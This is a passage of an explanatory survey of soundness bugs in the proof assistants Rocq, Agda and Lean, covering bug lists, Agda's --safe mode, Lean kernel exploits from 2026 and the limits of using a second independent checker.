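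The table below counts Barras, Dénès, Gilbert, Herbelin, Letouzey, Melquiond, Pédrot, Roux, Sozeau, Tassi and Werner as developers, and everyone else as an outsider. The distinction isn't sharp, because some of the outsiders also work on Rocq. Jason Gross maintains its tool for shrinking bug reports, and Erbsen reviews changes to the code.

| Area | Developers only | Developers and outsiders | Outsiders only |
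|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Universes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Typing rules | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Library axioms | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Modules | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Primitive projections | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other fixed bugs | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Not fixed | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **39** | **5** | **11** |

Outsiders mainly found bugs where users can see something wrong. Gonthier, Catalin Hritcu, Martin Karup Jensen, Gross, and Buyse with Erbsen each found a fault in an evaluator. François Bobot and Gross found contradictions involving floating-point numbers. Anton Trunov noticed that the assumption report omitted unsafe options, and Gross found another such omission. Mario Carneiro found that coqchk didn't properly validate compiled files.

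No one outside the Rocq team is listed as the finder of any fixed bug in modules, universes or primitive projections. Somebody may notice the result of a wrong calculation, but when the kernel loses a condition on universe levels, there is no symptom until someone tries to exploit it. That requires knowing which conditions the kernel should keep, and few people outside the team do. So the number of universe bugs on the list partly reflects how much time a few developers spent looking for them.

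### What coqchk would have caught

The developers record coqchk as unaffected by 23 of the 49 fixed bugs and affected by ten. Its usefulness as a second check depends heavily on the type of bug.

| Area | coqchk free of the bug | coqchk has it too | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Universes | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Typing rules | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Library axioms | 1 | 0 | 5 |
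| Modules | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Primitive projections | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Other fixed bugs | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **23** | **10** | **16** |

Sixteen of the 23 are evaluator bugs, and coqchk avoids nearly all of these because it lacks the two fast evaluators. That reason is doubtful for one of the 16, the faulty 32-bit multiplication. Outside the evaluators and library axioms, coqchk had seven of the bugs and was free of six. Rechecking a proof with coqchk is therefore a good defence against evaluator bugs, but much less reliable against mistakes in the typing rules, which coqchk has often shared.

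Some faults lasted longer in coqchk than in Coq. In Coq 8.5 to 8.8, universe polymorphism could confuse a definition's own levels with global ones, and the fault remained in coqchk until 8.9 because it needed a separate repair. From 8.10, coqchk also failed to check the marks on constants that determine which values the kernel may skip in a comparison. Coq began to get these marks wrong only in 8.19.0, and coqchk would then have accepted the result. Gilbert found the problem, and the developers fixed both programs in 8.19.1.

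An unaffected coqchk also helps only people who run it. Nobody noticed the universe conditions missing from compiled files until Tassi did.

### The chance of hitting a bug by accident

People who trust Coq despite the list argue that nobody is likely to trigger these bugs by accident. The developers' estimates only partly support this.

| Stated risk of accidental use | Fixed bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
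| Low, or requires deliberate work | 16 | A wrong variable number in the guard checker |
| Depends on using a certain feature | 10 | Memory errors with built-in arrays |
| Medium or higher for ordinary use | 9 | Wrong multiplication on 32-bit computers |
| Not stated | 14 | More than 256 constructors |

Among the 35 bugs with a stated risk, the developers thought 16 were unlikely to matter unless someone deliberately exploited them. Another ten put only users of the affected feature at risk. For the bug with built-in arrays in 8.13.0, for example, the developers rated the risk "none" for people who didn't use them and "systematic" for people who did. They thought an ordinary user could well run into the remaining nine, which include the two 2019 bugs in template polymorphism that coqchk could not reliably catch.

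But a user can run into a fault without proving anything false. A wrong comparison can also make a valid proof fail, and a memory error usually crashes the program, which is why the developers expected people to notice a floating-point fault in 8.13.0. A false theorem results only if the proof needs the wrong step, which is rare when the user is trying to prove something true. No entry mentions a published theorem that somebody had to withdraw, although the list has no field for that. The argument from accident is therefore reasonable for honest users, even though the list uses the phrase "unlikely to be activated by chance" for more bugs than it fits. The argument doesn't apply to someone who wants a false proof accepted, because the ratings mostly concern accidents.

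### How long the bugs lay unnoticed

Eight of the fixed bugs have dates for both their introduction and their repair, at least to the month. The list does not give discovery dates, so the time from introduction to repair slightly overstates how long each bug went undiscovered.

| Bug | Introduced | Fixed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template polymorphism: level shared by a parameter and a constructor | May 2006 | Nov 2019 | 13 years 6 months |
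| Template polymorphism: side conditions not collected | May 2006 | Aug 2019 | 13 years 3 months |
| Template polymorphism: wrong variable number in a rule for case analysis | May 2006 | Jan 2014 | 7 years 8 months |
| Template polymorphism: two parameters at one level | May 2006 | Oct 2011 | 5 years 4 months |
| Set treated as Prop | May 2008 | Sept 2010 | 2 years 4 months |
| Real-number axioms in conflict with the rules for Set | June 2002 | Oct 2004 | 2 years 4 months |
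| Termination check missing for some arguments of projections | May 2014 | July 2016 | 2 years 3 months |
| Records that could be recursive without a proper termination check | Sept 2014 | March 2016 | 1 year 6 months |

The eight bugs lasted six years on average. The developers trace the four that lasted longest to the same change, made on 23 May 2006. Those four lasted ten years on average, and the other four lasted about two. The overall average is therefore long because people kept finding new bugs in one difficult feature.

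Eight out of 49 is also a small and probably unusual sample, since somebody had to identify the change responsible for each bug. Among the bugs dated only by version, a fault in modules probably arrived in 7.4 and lasted until 8.15.0, well over a decade later. A way for tactics to tamper with values stored for the virtual machine lasted from 8.1 to 8.16.1. A dozen others affected the releases of only a single version, such as 8.13.0 and 8.13.1. Many of these came with a new feature and were gone within a few updates.

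A bug's recorded date of introduction can also become earlier as people learn more. When the developers fixed a fault in how the virtual machine handles universes, the announcement of Coq 8.7.2 described it as affecting all releases since 8.5. The list now marks it as possibly exploitable since 8.1.

### The rate of one critical bug a year

Sozeau and colleagues' much-quoted estimate is that people have found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq. The list now suggests a higher rate of roughly two and a half a year, with 49 repairs over about twenty years, from October 2004 to version 8.20. Without the six conflicts with library axioms, the rate is just over two a year.

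The average also combines two different rates. The developers fixed 23 of the bugs before version 8.10, over nearly 15 years, which is about one and a half a year. They fixed the other 26 in versions 8.10 to 8.20, over about five years, which is roughly five a year. One a year is therefore roughly right, if slightly low, for the earlier period, but far too low for the later one.

This doesn't show that work on Coq's kernel became less careful. Eleven of the 26 later bugs involve built-in integers, floating-point numbers or arrays, which the developers added between 8.10 and 8.13. Two more involve the marks for irrelevant values, which arrived with SProp in 8.10, and the change that added SProp also introduced the confusion between two levels above Set. Gilbert and Melquiond were looking for bugs in this new code, and the developers may also have written up recent bugs more faithfully than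 old ones. All of this affects any rate calculated from the list.

The pace did not slacken after 8.20. When the developers announced Rocq 9.1 in September 2025, the first change they named was the repair of incorrect guard checking that led to inconsistencies. The changelog describes four such faults:

- The guard checker forgot to look for forbidden recursive calls hidden in arguments other than the one that has to get smaller.
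- It did not fully check case analyses nested inside one another.
- It simplified terms incorrectly when a recursive function stood in the way.
- It accepted definitions that contradict propositional extensionality.

Gilbert fixed the problems with hidden calls and nested case analyses, and Yann Leray fixed the other two. Barras and Dénès had already made the guard checker stricter in 2014 to resolve the conflict with propositional extensionality, so either their repair was incomplete or a later change undid part of it. The changelog doesn't record which. Pédrot also fixed an inconsistency in modules, bringing the total to five inconsistencies fixed in version 9.1, six months after 9.0.

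Another fault in the guard checker remained until version 9.2, released in March 2026. Some arguments of a recursive function stay the same in every call, and the checker can rely on this when it tests for termination. According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, the checker looked only at calls that a function makes to itself. If several functions were defined together, an argument could grow when one function called another, and the checker would still treat it as constant. VulnCheck credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding the fault and dates it to version 8.20, so the 8.20.0 edition of the list omitted a soundness bug in that release that nobody had yet recorded.

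The changelog lists who fixed each of these bugs, but for most of them it omits who found the bug and which version introduced it. It also doesn't cover coqchk or the risk of using a bug by accident. Readers need those details to compare the newer bugs with the 49 older ones. The number of bugs to document has kept rising, partly because people used Claude to search Rocq for bugs in 2026. According to Debian's package tracker, Rocq had reached version 9.3.0 by 26 September 2026.

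## Agda's issue tracker and the --safe option

Agda users write most proofs directly as functions, without tactics. One large program reads these functions, fills in what the user left out and checks whether the result is valid. Agda has no small separate kernel to recheck the finished proof, so a mistake in almost any part of the type checker can let a contradiction through. The `--double-check` option checks finished terms a second time, but the same program does this check. The option is off by default, according to the release notes for Agda 2.6.2.

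Researchers use Agda to try out new ideas about types. Some of its features are known to be inconsistent, and nobody has shown that all the others are consistent. The option `--safe` therefore marks the part of the language that the developers mean to be consistent. Rocq and Lean can list the axioms a theorem uses after it has been proved, whereas Agda under `--safe` rejects any file that uses an axiom or a risky feature. A proof of False is a soundness bug if it passes under `--safe`, but not if it needs an option that `--safe` forbids.

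### What --safe forbids

The table follows the list in Agda's manual as of June 2026. Names in capitals are pragmas, which are instructions to Agda inside a source file.

| Forbidden under `--safe` | Reason |
|---|---|
| `postulate` | Assumes any axiom, including False |
| `--allow-unsolved-metas` | Accepts unfinished proofs |
| `--allow-incomplete-matches`, `NON_COVERING` | Accepts functions and proofs that leave out cases |
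| `--no-positivity-check`, `NO_POSITIVITY_CHECK`, `POLARITY` | Allows non-terminating programs through types that are not strictly positive |
| `--no-termination-check`, `TERMINATING`, `NON_TERMINATING` | A program that loops can have any type |
| `--type-in-type`, `--omega-in-omega`, `NO_UNIVERSE_CHECK` | Allows Hurkens' paradox |
| `INJECTIVE` | Users can declare that a function never gives the same output twice when it does |
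| `ETA` | Can make Agda loop on recursive records |
| `--injective-type-constructors` | Contradicts excluded middle, the axiom that every proposition is true or false |
| `--sized-types` | Lacks checks against inconsistent uses of sizes |
| `--experimental-irrelevance`, `--irrelevant-projections` | Potentially unsound uses of values that Agda ignores in comparisons |
| `--rewriting` | Turns any equation into a computation rule, so evaluation may no longer settle on one answer |
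| `--cumulativity` | Agda guesses universe levels poorly with this option |
| `--no-load-primitives` | Users can set up universes and levels by hand |
| `--allow-exec` | Runs other programs during type checking |
| `COMPILE` | Can change the meaning of code during compilation |
| `--cubical-compatible` with `--with-K` | Univalence contradicts K |
| `primEraseEquality` with `--without-K` | Users can derive K after turning it off |
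| `--flat-split` with `--without-K` | The manual gives no reason |
| `--large-indices` with `--without-K` or with `--forced-argument-recursion` | Both combinations are known to be inconsistent |

The last four rows list combinations that `--safe` forbids. K is the principle that the only proof that a thing equals itself is the trivial one. Univalence, which holds in the extension called Cubical Agda, makes equivalent types equal. The type of booleans is equivalent to itself in two ways, one that leaves `true` and `false` alone and one that swaps them, so univalence gives two different proofs that the type equals itself. K makes these two proofs equal, which implies that `true` equals `false`. Both principles are useful, so Agda offers both, but `--safe` doesn't allow them in the same file.

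A safe module can import only safe modules, since otherwise a user could hide a postulate in another file. Agda did not always enforce this rule. The manual for version 2.5.3 warned that a `--safe` pragma in a file had no effect on the files it imported, so users could trust only the command-line option. The standard library of the time also mixed postulates into ordinary modules, which made `--safe` useless for almost any project that depended on the library.

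Bugs in the enforcement of `--safe` form a separate category because exploiting them takes no knowledge of logic. Until version 2.6.4, Agda accepted the `TERMINATING` pragma in safe mode if the user put it in a certain kind of block of mutually dependent definitions. Version 2.8.0, from July 2025, accepted postulates in safe mode. The repair concerned `let` expressions, which introduce local definitions, so users could presumably put postulates there. According to the release notes for 2.8.0, one of the issues closed in that version was that the specification of `--safe` left out the pragmas.

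### From the mailing list to the tracker

In May 2009 Dan Doel wrote to the Agda mailing list that Agda had accepted his proof that every function is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. This implies that `true` equals `false`, because a function can send both to 0. Sicard-Ramírez replied in *Proof of False* (2009) that the bug had been fixed three hours earlier and linked to issue 160 on Google Code, which then hosted the tracker.

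Setzer (2012), in *Short proof of falsity*, posted another contradiction, which begins with what looks like a typing mistake. In simplified notation:

```
N := zero N | suc N
empty : N -> False
empty (zero y) := empty y
empty (suc y)  := empty y
```

Here `zero` takes an argument, so building a member of `N` always requires another member, and `N` is empty. The function `empty` is therefore legitimate. But a pragma lets users declare which type represents the natural numbers, so that they can write digits, and Agda accepted `N`. The digit 0 then counted as a member of an empty type, and `empty 0` proved False. Fourteen years later the developers fixed a similar mistake in issue 8453, where Agda accepted the wrong kind of type as its built-in type of pairs.

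The tracker is now on GitHub, where these reports get the label `false`. Agda's *Issues* defines it as "Proof of the empty type which checks without known-unsafe flags". Developers also add labels for the part of Agda at fault and, if necessary, `release blocker`, which means the next version has to wait. In April 2024, two of the newest issues had the label `false`. One, also a release blocker, concerned irrelevant projections, and the other concerned sized types.

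The `false` label covers more than `--safe` does, since it was applied to issues with sized types even after safe mode disallowed them. It can also miss relevant reports. Mike Shulman's complaint about "semantically unjustified coinduction" was labelled as a guardedness checker issue and a duplicate, but not as `false`.

Once a repair is ready, a developer closes the issue and the release notes list its number and title. Agda's *Releases* lists a typical example, issue 7033, as closed in version 2.6.4.2. Cubical Agda adds its own cases to a user's function to describe how it behaves on equalities between types. A catch-all case written by the user could take precedence over these added cases, which led to a proof of False. Developers fixed this by moving the added cases above the catch-alls.

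Agda's release notes sometimes give the version that introduced a fault, but they have no "found by" field like the one in Rocq's list. The people named on the mailing list as finding faults include both developers and researchers who used Agda for their own work.

### Sized types

Abel (2010), in *MiniAgda*, called sized types a "theoretically well-understood tool" for checking that recursive definitions terminate. An ordinary termination checker often fails to recognise that a piece of the argument is smaller once another function has handled it. With sized types, a value's type includes a bound on its depth, and each recursive call must take an argument with a smaller bound. The bound stays in the type when other functions handle the value.

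Values without a known bound have size ∞. Agda treats ∞ as smaller than itself, so that the tail of an endless list can also be endless. But recursion on sizes is safe only if every descending chain of sizes ends, and the chain ∞ > ∞ > ∞ > … never does.

In issue 3026, Agda let users prove that all such chains end anyway. With this result they can prove a statement about every size by induction, assuming it for all sizes below i while proving it for i. Take the statement "i is not below itself", and assume it holds for all sizes below i. If i were below itself, the statement would hold for i, so i would not be below itself, which is a contradiction. The statement therefore holds for every size, including ∞. But in Agda ∞ is below itself, so False follows.

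In April 2020 Joey Eremondi asked on the mailing list whether this also affected `--safe`. Pitts answered yes in *Nat Fuel vs Sized Types (and other Sized Type questions)* (2020) and attached a file that showed it. In October, when another user was puzzled by a termination error, Pitts wrote in *nontermination and Sized types* (2020) that he believed the issue was still open in version 2.6.1.

Two weeks later Rusu (2020), in *slightly wrong sized datatype definition leads to proof of False*, posted a contradiction based on a faulty definition of the natural numbers with sizes. It too passed under `--safe`. The replies show how hard it can be to decide whether a contradiction is new:

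- Manuel Bärenz placed it in a "longer tradition" of trouble with sized types and cited three earlier issues. He suspected a new kind of fault, because the script used neither ∞ nor equality.
- Rusu himself considered it an elaboration of issue 3026.
- Andrea Vezzosi thought it had little to do with sized types. He blamed the check on absurd patterns, with which a user tells Agda that a case cannot occur. He added that Rusu's type also contained a point at infinity, so it was natural for one of its numbers to equal its own successor.
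- Frédéric Blanqui wondered whether the implementation was really the only problem, since some of the issues were years old, and asked where he could read the theory behind it.

A later message in *slightly wrong sized datatype definition leads to proof of False* objected to Vezzosi's second point, arguing that Agda had accepted the type in safe mode and shouldn't have, whatever the type resembled.

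The developers forbade sized types under `--safe` in version 2.6.2 (2021), and the release notes cite issues 1201, 1946, 2820 and 3026 as the reason. The current manual attributes the problem to missing checks, which implies that sizes are sound if people use them properly. But without those checks, users have to judge for themselves what proper use is, and they were still reporting contradictions from sized types on the tracker in March 2024.

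### Sized types together with guardedness

Before version 2.6.2 the developers had tried a narrower exclusion. Agda's manual for 2.6.1 forbade sized types in safe mode only in combination with guardedness, the rule for recursive definitions of coinductive values. With both features on, Agda could treat one type as inductive and coinductive at once. MiniAgda's *Coinductive records are also treated as inductive by termination checker* (2014), a bug report for Abel's experimental language, shows the danger in a few lines. Without the sizes, it amounts to this:

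```
R := delay R
inh : R
inh := delay inh
elim : R -> False
elim (delay r) := elim r
```

`inh` is an endless series of delays, which is a legitimate value if `R` is coinductive, because its values may then be infinite. `elim` removes one delay at each step, so it terminates if `R` is inductive and every value is finite. Accepting both definitions for the same `R` gives `elim inh`, a proof of False that never finishes computing.

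Agda's manual for 2.6.4 still listed this combination, with a note that it "might be fixed in the future". The manual for 2.7.0 lists sized types on their own. The developers seem to have documented the wider ban only then, three years after they introduced it.

### Issue 6654: large indices

For large indices, the developers found a repair that kept most of the feature. An index is a value that forms part of a type, such as the length in "lists of length 3". A type's universe level normally has to be at least as high as the level of anything its constructors store. Agda used to make an exception when the index already determined the stored value, because the constructor then adds no information and counting the value's level seemed unnecessary.

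The trouble came from the termination checker, which still treated the stored value as a smaller piece of the whole. The following example, in simplified notation, shows why that is dangerous:

```
V x := c (x : (A : Type) -> A -> A)
f : V x -> False
f (c x) := f (x (V x) (c x))
```

The constructor `c` stores a function `x` that takes and returns a value of type `A`, for any type `A`. `x` is also the index in `V x`. Termination checkers generally count the result of a stored function as smaller than the constructor that stores it, because this is true of ordinary trees, so the recursive call looks acceptable. But if `x` is the identity function, then `x (V x) (c x)` is `c x`, and `f` calls itself on the same argument forever, which makes `f (c identity)` a proof of False.

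A type that stores `x` is normally one universe level above the types that `x` accepts, so `x` cannot take `V x` as an argument. The exception for indices allowed this. Agda's release notes for 2.6.4 describe the fault in general terms as a conflict between structural recursion and impredicativity.

*reply to Agda 2.6.3.20230805*, a mailing list message from August 2023, credits plt-amy, the GitHub name of the Agda developer Amélia Liao, with finding the problem and describes the fix as adding checks back. According to its release notes, Agda 2.6.0 had indeed banned large indices, though only for users who turned off K.

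Since version 2.6.4, Agda has counted the size of every stored value by default. Users who need large indices can turn on `--large-indices`, and a second option makes the termination checker ignore values that an index determines. Safe mode allows large indices only when that second option and K are both on, so users give up either the large index or the recursion that makes it dangerous. The developers could offer this choice because they understood which two rules conflicted. For sized types, participants in the 2020 thread couldn't agree on which component was at fault.

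### The releases of 2025 and 2026

The release notes for Agda 2.8.0 list consistency problems together with other bugs, but several issue titles clearly describe them. In issue 7751, copying a data type through a module let a definition wrongly pass the termination checker. In issue 7668, the positivity checker accepted a definition that was inconsistent in Cubical Agda.

The notes for version 2.9.0 (2026), which Stackage's *Agda* reproduces, have a separate heading for consistency issues with 21 entries. Sorted by their titles, they cover most of the type checker:

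| Part of Agda | Closed issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination, positivity and the analysis of unused arguments | 5 | A universe level counts as unused |
| Pattern matching | 4 | A module inside a case records the wrong types |
| Evaluation | 3 | Two ways of running a function disagree |
| Cubical features | 2 | Agda fails to check the endpoints of a path |
| Records and projections | 2 | Agda drops an argument that it needs |
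| Built-in types | 1 | The type of pairs need not consist of pairs |
| Irrelevance | 1 | Agda uses values it should ignore |
| Safe mode | 1 | Agda accepts postulates |
| Stored files | 1 | 0.0 and -0.0 become the same number |
| Sharp modality (an experimental feature) | 1 | A value escapes its restrictions |
| **Total** | **21** | |

Several of these issues resemble bugs in Rocq. The three evaluation issues concern differences between running a function from its original clauses and running it from the decision tree Agda compiles them into. Rocq's evaluators have similarly given different results. Issue 8697, about the two zeros, affected what Agda writes to disk, and Rocq's issue 3243 affected how Rocq wrote universe constraints to disk.

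Issue 8688 shows how an optimization can break the universe rules. Agda looks for arguments that a function never uses and skips them when it compares two calls. The analysis didn't look inside universes, so for a function like this one it concluded that the result didn't depend on the level:

```
U l := Type l
```

Agda could then treat `U 0` and `U 1` as equal although they are universes of different levels. The fix makes the analysis check inside universes too.

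The notes explicitly mention a published proof of False for only four of the 21 entries. For the rest, they just describe the fault. Thirteen of the 21 have issue numbers between 8683 and 8704, so people probably found them in one concentrated search, although the notes don't identify who filed them. The notes trace four of the faults to specific earlier versions, the oldest being 2.5.2, from 2016. A rise in the number of closed issues can therefore reflect a harder search for old bugs, as it did in Rocq.

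### Excluding a feature instead of repairing it

Issue 8698, the oldest of those four, involved named modules defined inside a `with` case. When a function examines an intermediate result using `with`, Agda may change the types of the variables in scope. A named module defined there inherited these variables but recorded incorrect types for them, so other code could give the module arguments of the wrong type and prove False. Version 2.9.0 rejects named modules in that position for all users, rather than trying to correct the recorded types. Anonymous local definitions still work, so most users lose little.

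Excluding a feature is quick and reliable, and it doesn't require anyone to work out the correct theory first. The developers have also excluded features as a precaution. Version 2.5.3 excluded one extension because, according to the manual, "it's not yet clear if this extension is consistent". The developers likewise removed the `ETA` pragma from safe mode in version 2.6.1, and they replaced it with a new pragma in version 2.9.0.

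Excluding a feature from safe mode hurts people who already depend on it. When Agda's developers excluded sized types, every library that used them could no longer use safe mode, and neither could any library that imported those. Exclusion also removes much of the pressure to repair the feature, since the developers can point out that nobody promised it was safe. Sized types have gone five years without a repair.

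Excluding features from `--safe` also makes any count of Agda's soundness bugs hard to interpret. The four issues that led to the ban on sized types were contradictions in safe mode until version 2.6.2, which banned sized types from that mode without correcting the underlying faults. A count restricted to `--safe` falls at that version because the safe language became smaller. A count of issues labelled `false` still includes new reports about sized types, and a count of repairs may include the ban as one fix, four fixes or none.

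## Lean's public threads, issue reports and second checkers

Lean's developers don't appear to keep a single list of soundness bugs like Rocq's, so readers have to piece the history together from several places. People usually discuss a suspicious proof first on Zulip, a chat service where Lean's discussions are public. Someone who can reproduce the fault opens an issue on GitHub, a developer proposes a code change (a pull request), and the release notes list the change. Issues and pull requests share one series of numbers, so a bug and its fix have different numbers. For example, the Collatz bug of July 2026 is issue 14576, and its fix is pull request 14577.

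The nearest thing to an official list is a section on kernel fixes in the release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026). Most of its twelve entries indicate whether the change fixed a soundness bug and whether the bug affected users of comparator, Lean's tool for rechecking untrusted proofs. Rocq's list also gives the finder, the version that introduced the bug and a proof of False. Lean's notes omit these details, so users can tell whether they need to upgrade but not how long they were exposed.

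Some of the missing details are on the Lean Kernel Arena website, which tests many checkers on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026 the collection contained 97 invalid proofs. Some began as real proofs of False, and their pages record where the bug came from and which change fixed it. But nobody can count Lean's soundness bugs from the arena, because one bug may have several tests and many tests belong to a tutorial for people who write checkers.

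People also tend to report these bugs in public. Brossard pointed out in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026) that in early August 2026 the project had no security policy and hadn't enabled GitHub's private reporting. A working proof of False could therefore be online before anyone had written a fix.

### How Lean users recheck a proof they don't trust

Metaprograms in a Lean file can change what the notation means or tamper with the program's memory. Anyone rechecking a stranger's proof therefore has to rule out tampering as well as kernel bugs, and no single tool does both.

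| Tool | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| lean4checker | Lean's compiled files | Runs the official kernel again |
| SafeVerify | Lean's compiled files | Runs the official kernel again and compares the theorem with a trusted statement |
| comparator | Proofs exported as text | Makes the same comparison, but keeps the untrusted code in a sandbox |
| nanoda | Proofs exported as text | Checks them with a separately written kernel |

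Comparator is mainly a defence against tampering. The user supplies a trusted file that states the theorem. Comparator runs the untrusted solution in a sandbox that blocks network access and restricts what the solution can read and write. The finished definitions and proofs leave the sandbox as text, and comparator checks them against the user's statement. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains that this text contains no code to run, so an attacker can't use it to tamper with the check.

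This doesn't help if the kernel accepts a wrong proof. To catch that, users need an external checker such as nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust and which comparator users can also run. In Lean Kernel Arena's November figures, nanoda took about 16 minutes of processor time to check mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, while the official kernel took 34. Lean4lean is less useful here because it derives from the official kernel and, according to the arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, probably shares some of its bugs.

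### The exploit of January 2026

The difference between reading compiled files and reading text mattered in January 2026. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) gave a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was only a few lines long. The assumption report listed only one standard axiom, and both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the proof.

Hanson had used a metaprogram to put into memory a malformed number that no ordinary Lean program could build. The kernel uses built-in routines to compare natural numbers quickly, and these gave incorrect results for the malformed number. As a result, the kernel accepted that the number was neither at most a certain bound nor above it, which is a contradiction.

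Comparator rejected the proof. The exporter had written the malformed object as an ordinary number, and one of the two claims is false for that number. Compiled files preserve the object exactly as it was in memory, so tools that load them also load the malformed object.

SafeVerify's maintainer, who posts as GasStationManager, published a fix about five and a half hours after Hanson's message. SafeVerify was already supposed to ban unsafe definitions, but it checked for them after replaying the proof, and the replay had skipped them. The fixed version checks for them before the replay.

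The participants disagreed about whether the kernel had a bug. Hanson wasn't sure, since he had deliberately sent it a malformed definition. When someone asked whether the proof was valid, he compared it to MissingNo, a glitch creature in the Pokémon games. GasStationManager thought that a kernel that handles numbers natively should do so robustly. Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, replied that numbers weren't the real issue. He argued that in everyday use Lean assumes a well-meaning user and cuts corners to be fast, and that its developers can't guard every memory access against someone who has already written to that memory. He suspected that Rocq's kernel would be vulnerable to similar tricks.

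Another participant, Vlad Tsyrklevich, asked why anyone except AI companies should care. He was more worried that opening someone else's proof might compromise his computer. Böving answered that people run automated proof competitions, and that developers can't correct every false claim on the internet by hand, so it helps to have a judge that nobody can fool without a real kernel bug.

### De Moura's claims of March 2026

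In March 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, claimed that all of its past soundness bugs had been in extension layers, that the developers had fixed each one within a day, and that an independent kernel had caught every one.

Extension layers are features, such as built-in arithmetic, that the kernel supports on top of the basic type theory for convenience or speed. Broekhoff (2025) lists several kernel extensions among the changes that came with Lean 4, officially released in 2023. If the core is sound and all the soundness bugs come from these extensions, people can concentrate their checking on them, and a user with an up-to-date Lean and a second kernel has little to fear.

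How well the claims hold depends on what counts as a soundness bug. Hanson's exploit involved an extension, but the fix was made in SafeVerify, and exporting the false proof to text stopped it before another kernel had to check it. If one agrees with Böving that the kernel was not at fault, this case doesn't count as a soundness bug, but the bugs of July 2026 were harder to dismiss.

### Issue 14484

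Patrick Hulin found the first of these with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. It involved opaque definitions, whose values the kernel checks and then hides from later proofs. The kernel must check that these values contain no free variables, meaning variables that nothing in the term introduces. A proof with a free variable may depend on an assumption that nobody has proved, like a written proof that begins "let x be a counterexample" without showing that one exists. The kernel checked for free variables in ordinary definitions and theorems but not in opaque definitions.

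Version 4.32.1 fixed the bug on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference, the bug never put comparator users at risk. Like Hanson's exploit, it worked only from inside the kernel's process, but the developers accepted it as a soundness bug in the kernel.

### The Collatz "disproof"

Three days later, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published his Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he knew it was false and used it "cheekily" to launch a company whose checker is formally verified. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did the copy of nanoda that people ran on it.

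On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a small proof of False and opened issue 14576. The first fix came one hour after the report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements. Lean 4.32.2 contains the fix, and its release notes (2026) are also dated 28 July.

The bug was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types, in which a type appears inside another type in its own definition. A tree whose node holds a list of trees is a simple example:

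```
Tree := node (List Tree)
```

The kernel can't check this definition as it stands, because the rules for `Tree` depend on those for `List`. It therefore makes a temporary copy of `List` that holds only trees, and checks the two types together:

```
Tree     := node TreeList
TreeList := nil | cons Tree TreeList
```

Breitner worked out in 2024 that Lean's kernel translates nested types itself. He had expected the elaborator to do this, so that the kernel would receive only the translated version (*nested inductives in the kernel*, 2024).

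The trouble came from parameters that a type never uses, which type theorists call phantom parameters. In the following example, `Tagged` takes a type `A` and a tag `t`, but its constructor stores only a member of `A`:

```
Tagged A t := tag A
E := leaf | mk (Tagged E junk)
```

The kernel makes a copy of `Tagged` in which `E` replaces `A` and `junk` replaces `t`. Since `t` doesn't occur in the constructor, `junk` vanishes from the copy:

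```
E       := leaf | mk TaggedE
TaggedE := tag E
```

The kernel checked the copy, found nothing wrong and accepted the original definition, which still contained `junk`. So `junk` could be an expression that breaks the typing rules. The repaired kernel checks the arguments before it hides the copy.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* describes the expression that replaces `junk` in the reduced proof. The expression reads a field of one record type from a value of an unrelated record type. If a kernel accepts a value of one type as a value of another, someone can make it accept a proof of True as a proof of False. A hash collision helps to disguise the expression. A hash is a short number that a program calculates from an expression to compare expressions quickly, and a collision occurs when two different expressions get the same hash, as occasionally happens. In January Böving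 had predicted trouble from expressions with forged hashes. A real collision is more dangerous because it remains after another program reads the exported text and recalculates the hashes.

The elaborator checks the arguments, so Kumar needed a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel. Comparator alone did not protect against this, because the false proof survives export.

### Why nanoda accepted it too

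Nanoda did not have the bug in nested types, and it checked the argument that the official kernel ignored. But when it checked an expression that reads a field from a record, it did not verify the name of the record type. Kumar's proof used an expression with the wrong name in that argument, so nanoda accepted it.

Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and the fix was a week old when Gopinathan reported the bug in Lean, so the Collatz proof passed only an outdated version of nanoda. According to the postmortem, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model he used had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that both bugs were discovered in the same month because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

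De Moura concluded that a second kernel still works as a defence, because the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs. He added that users have to keep both programs up to date. Up-to-date copies would have stopped this proof from 28 July on, and a current nanoda would have stopped it from the start. Lawrence Paulson took a less reassuring view of the case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, though he insisted that he wasn't gloating and that a monstrous bug might turn up in Isabelle the next day.

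### Why two checkers protect less against a deliberate search

It is tempting to multiply probabilities here. Suppose that one honest but wrong proof in a thousand gets past the official kernel, and one in a thousand gets past nanoda. If the two programs make unrelated mistakes, then

```
1/1000 x 1/1000 = 1/1,000,000
```

and a wrong proof gets past both only once in a million times. The second checker has made the pair a thousand times safer than the official kernel alone.

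This calculation assumes that wrong proofs turn up at random. Somebody who wants a false proof accepted can look for a flaw in each program and then write a proof that uses both. What matters then is the chance that the search succeeds. If a determined searcher has an even chance of finding a usable flaw in each program, the chance of finding one in both is

```
1/2 x 1/2 = 1/4
```

Nanoda now only halves the risk. If better tools raise the searcher's chance of beating each program to 9 in 10, the searcher will beat both 81 per cent of the time, and the second checker will reduce the risk by only a tenth.

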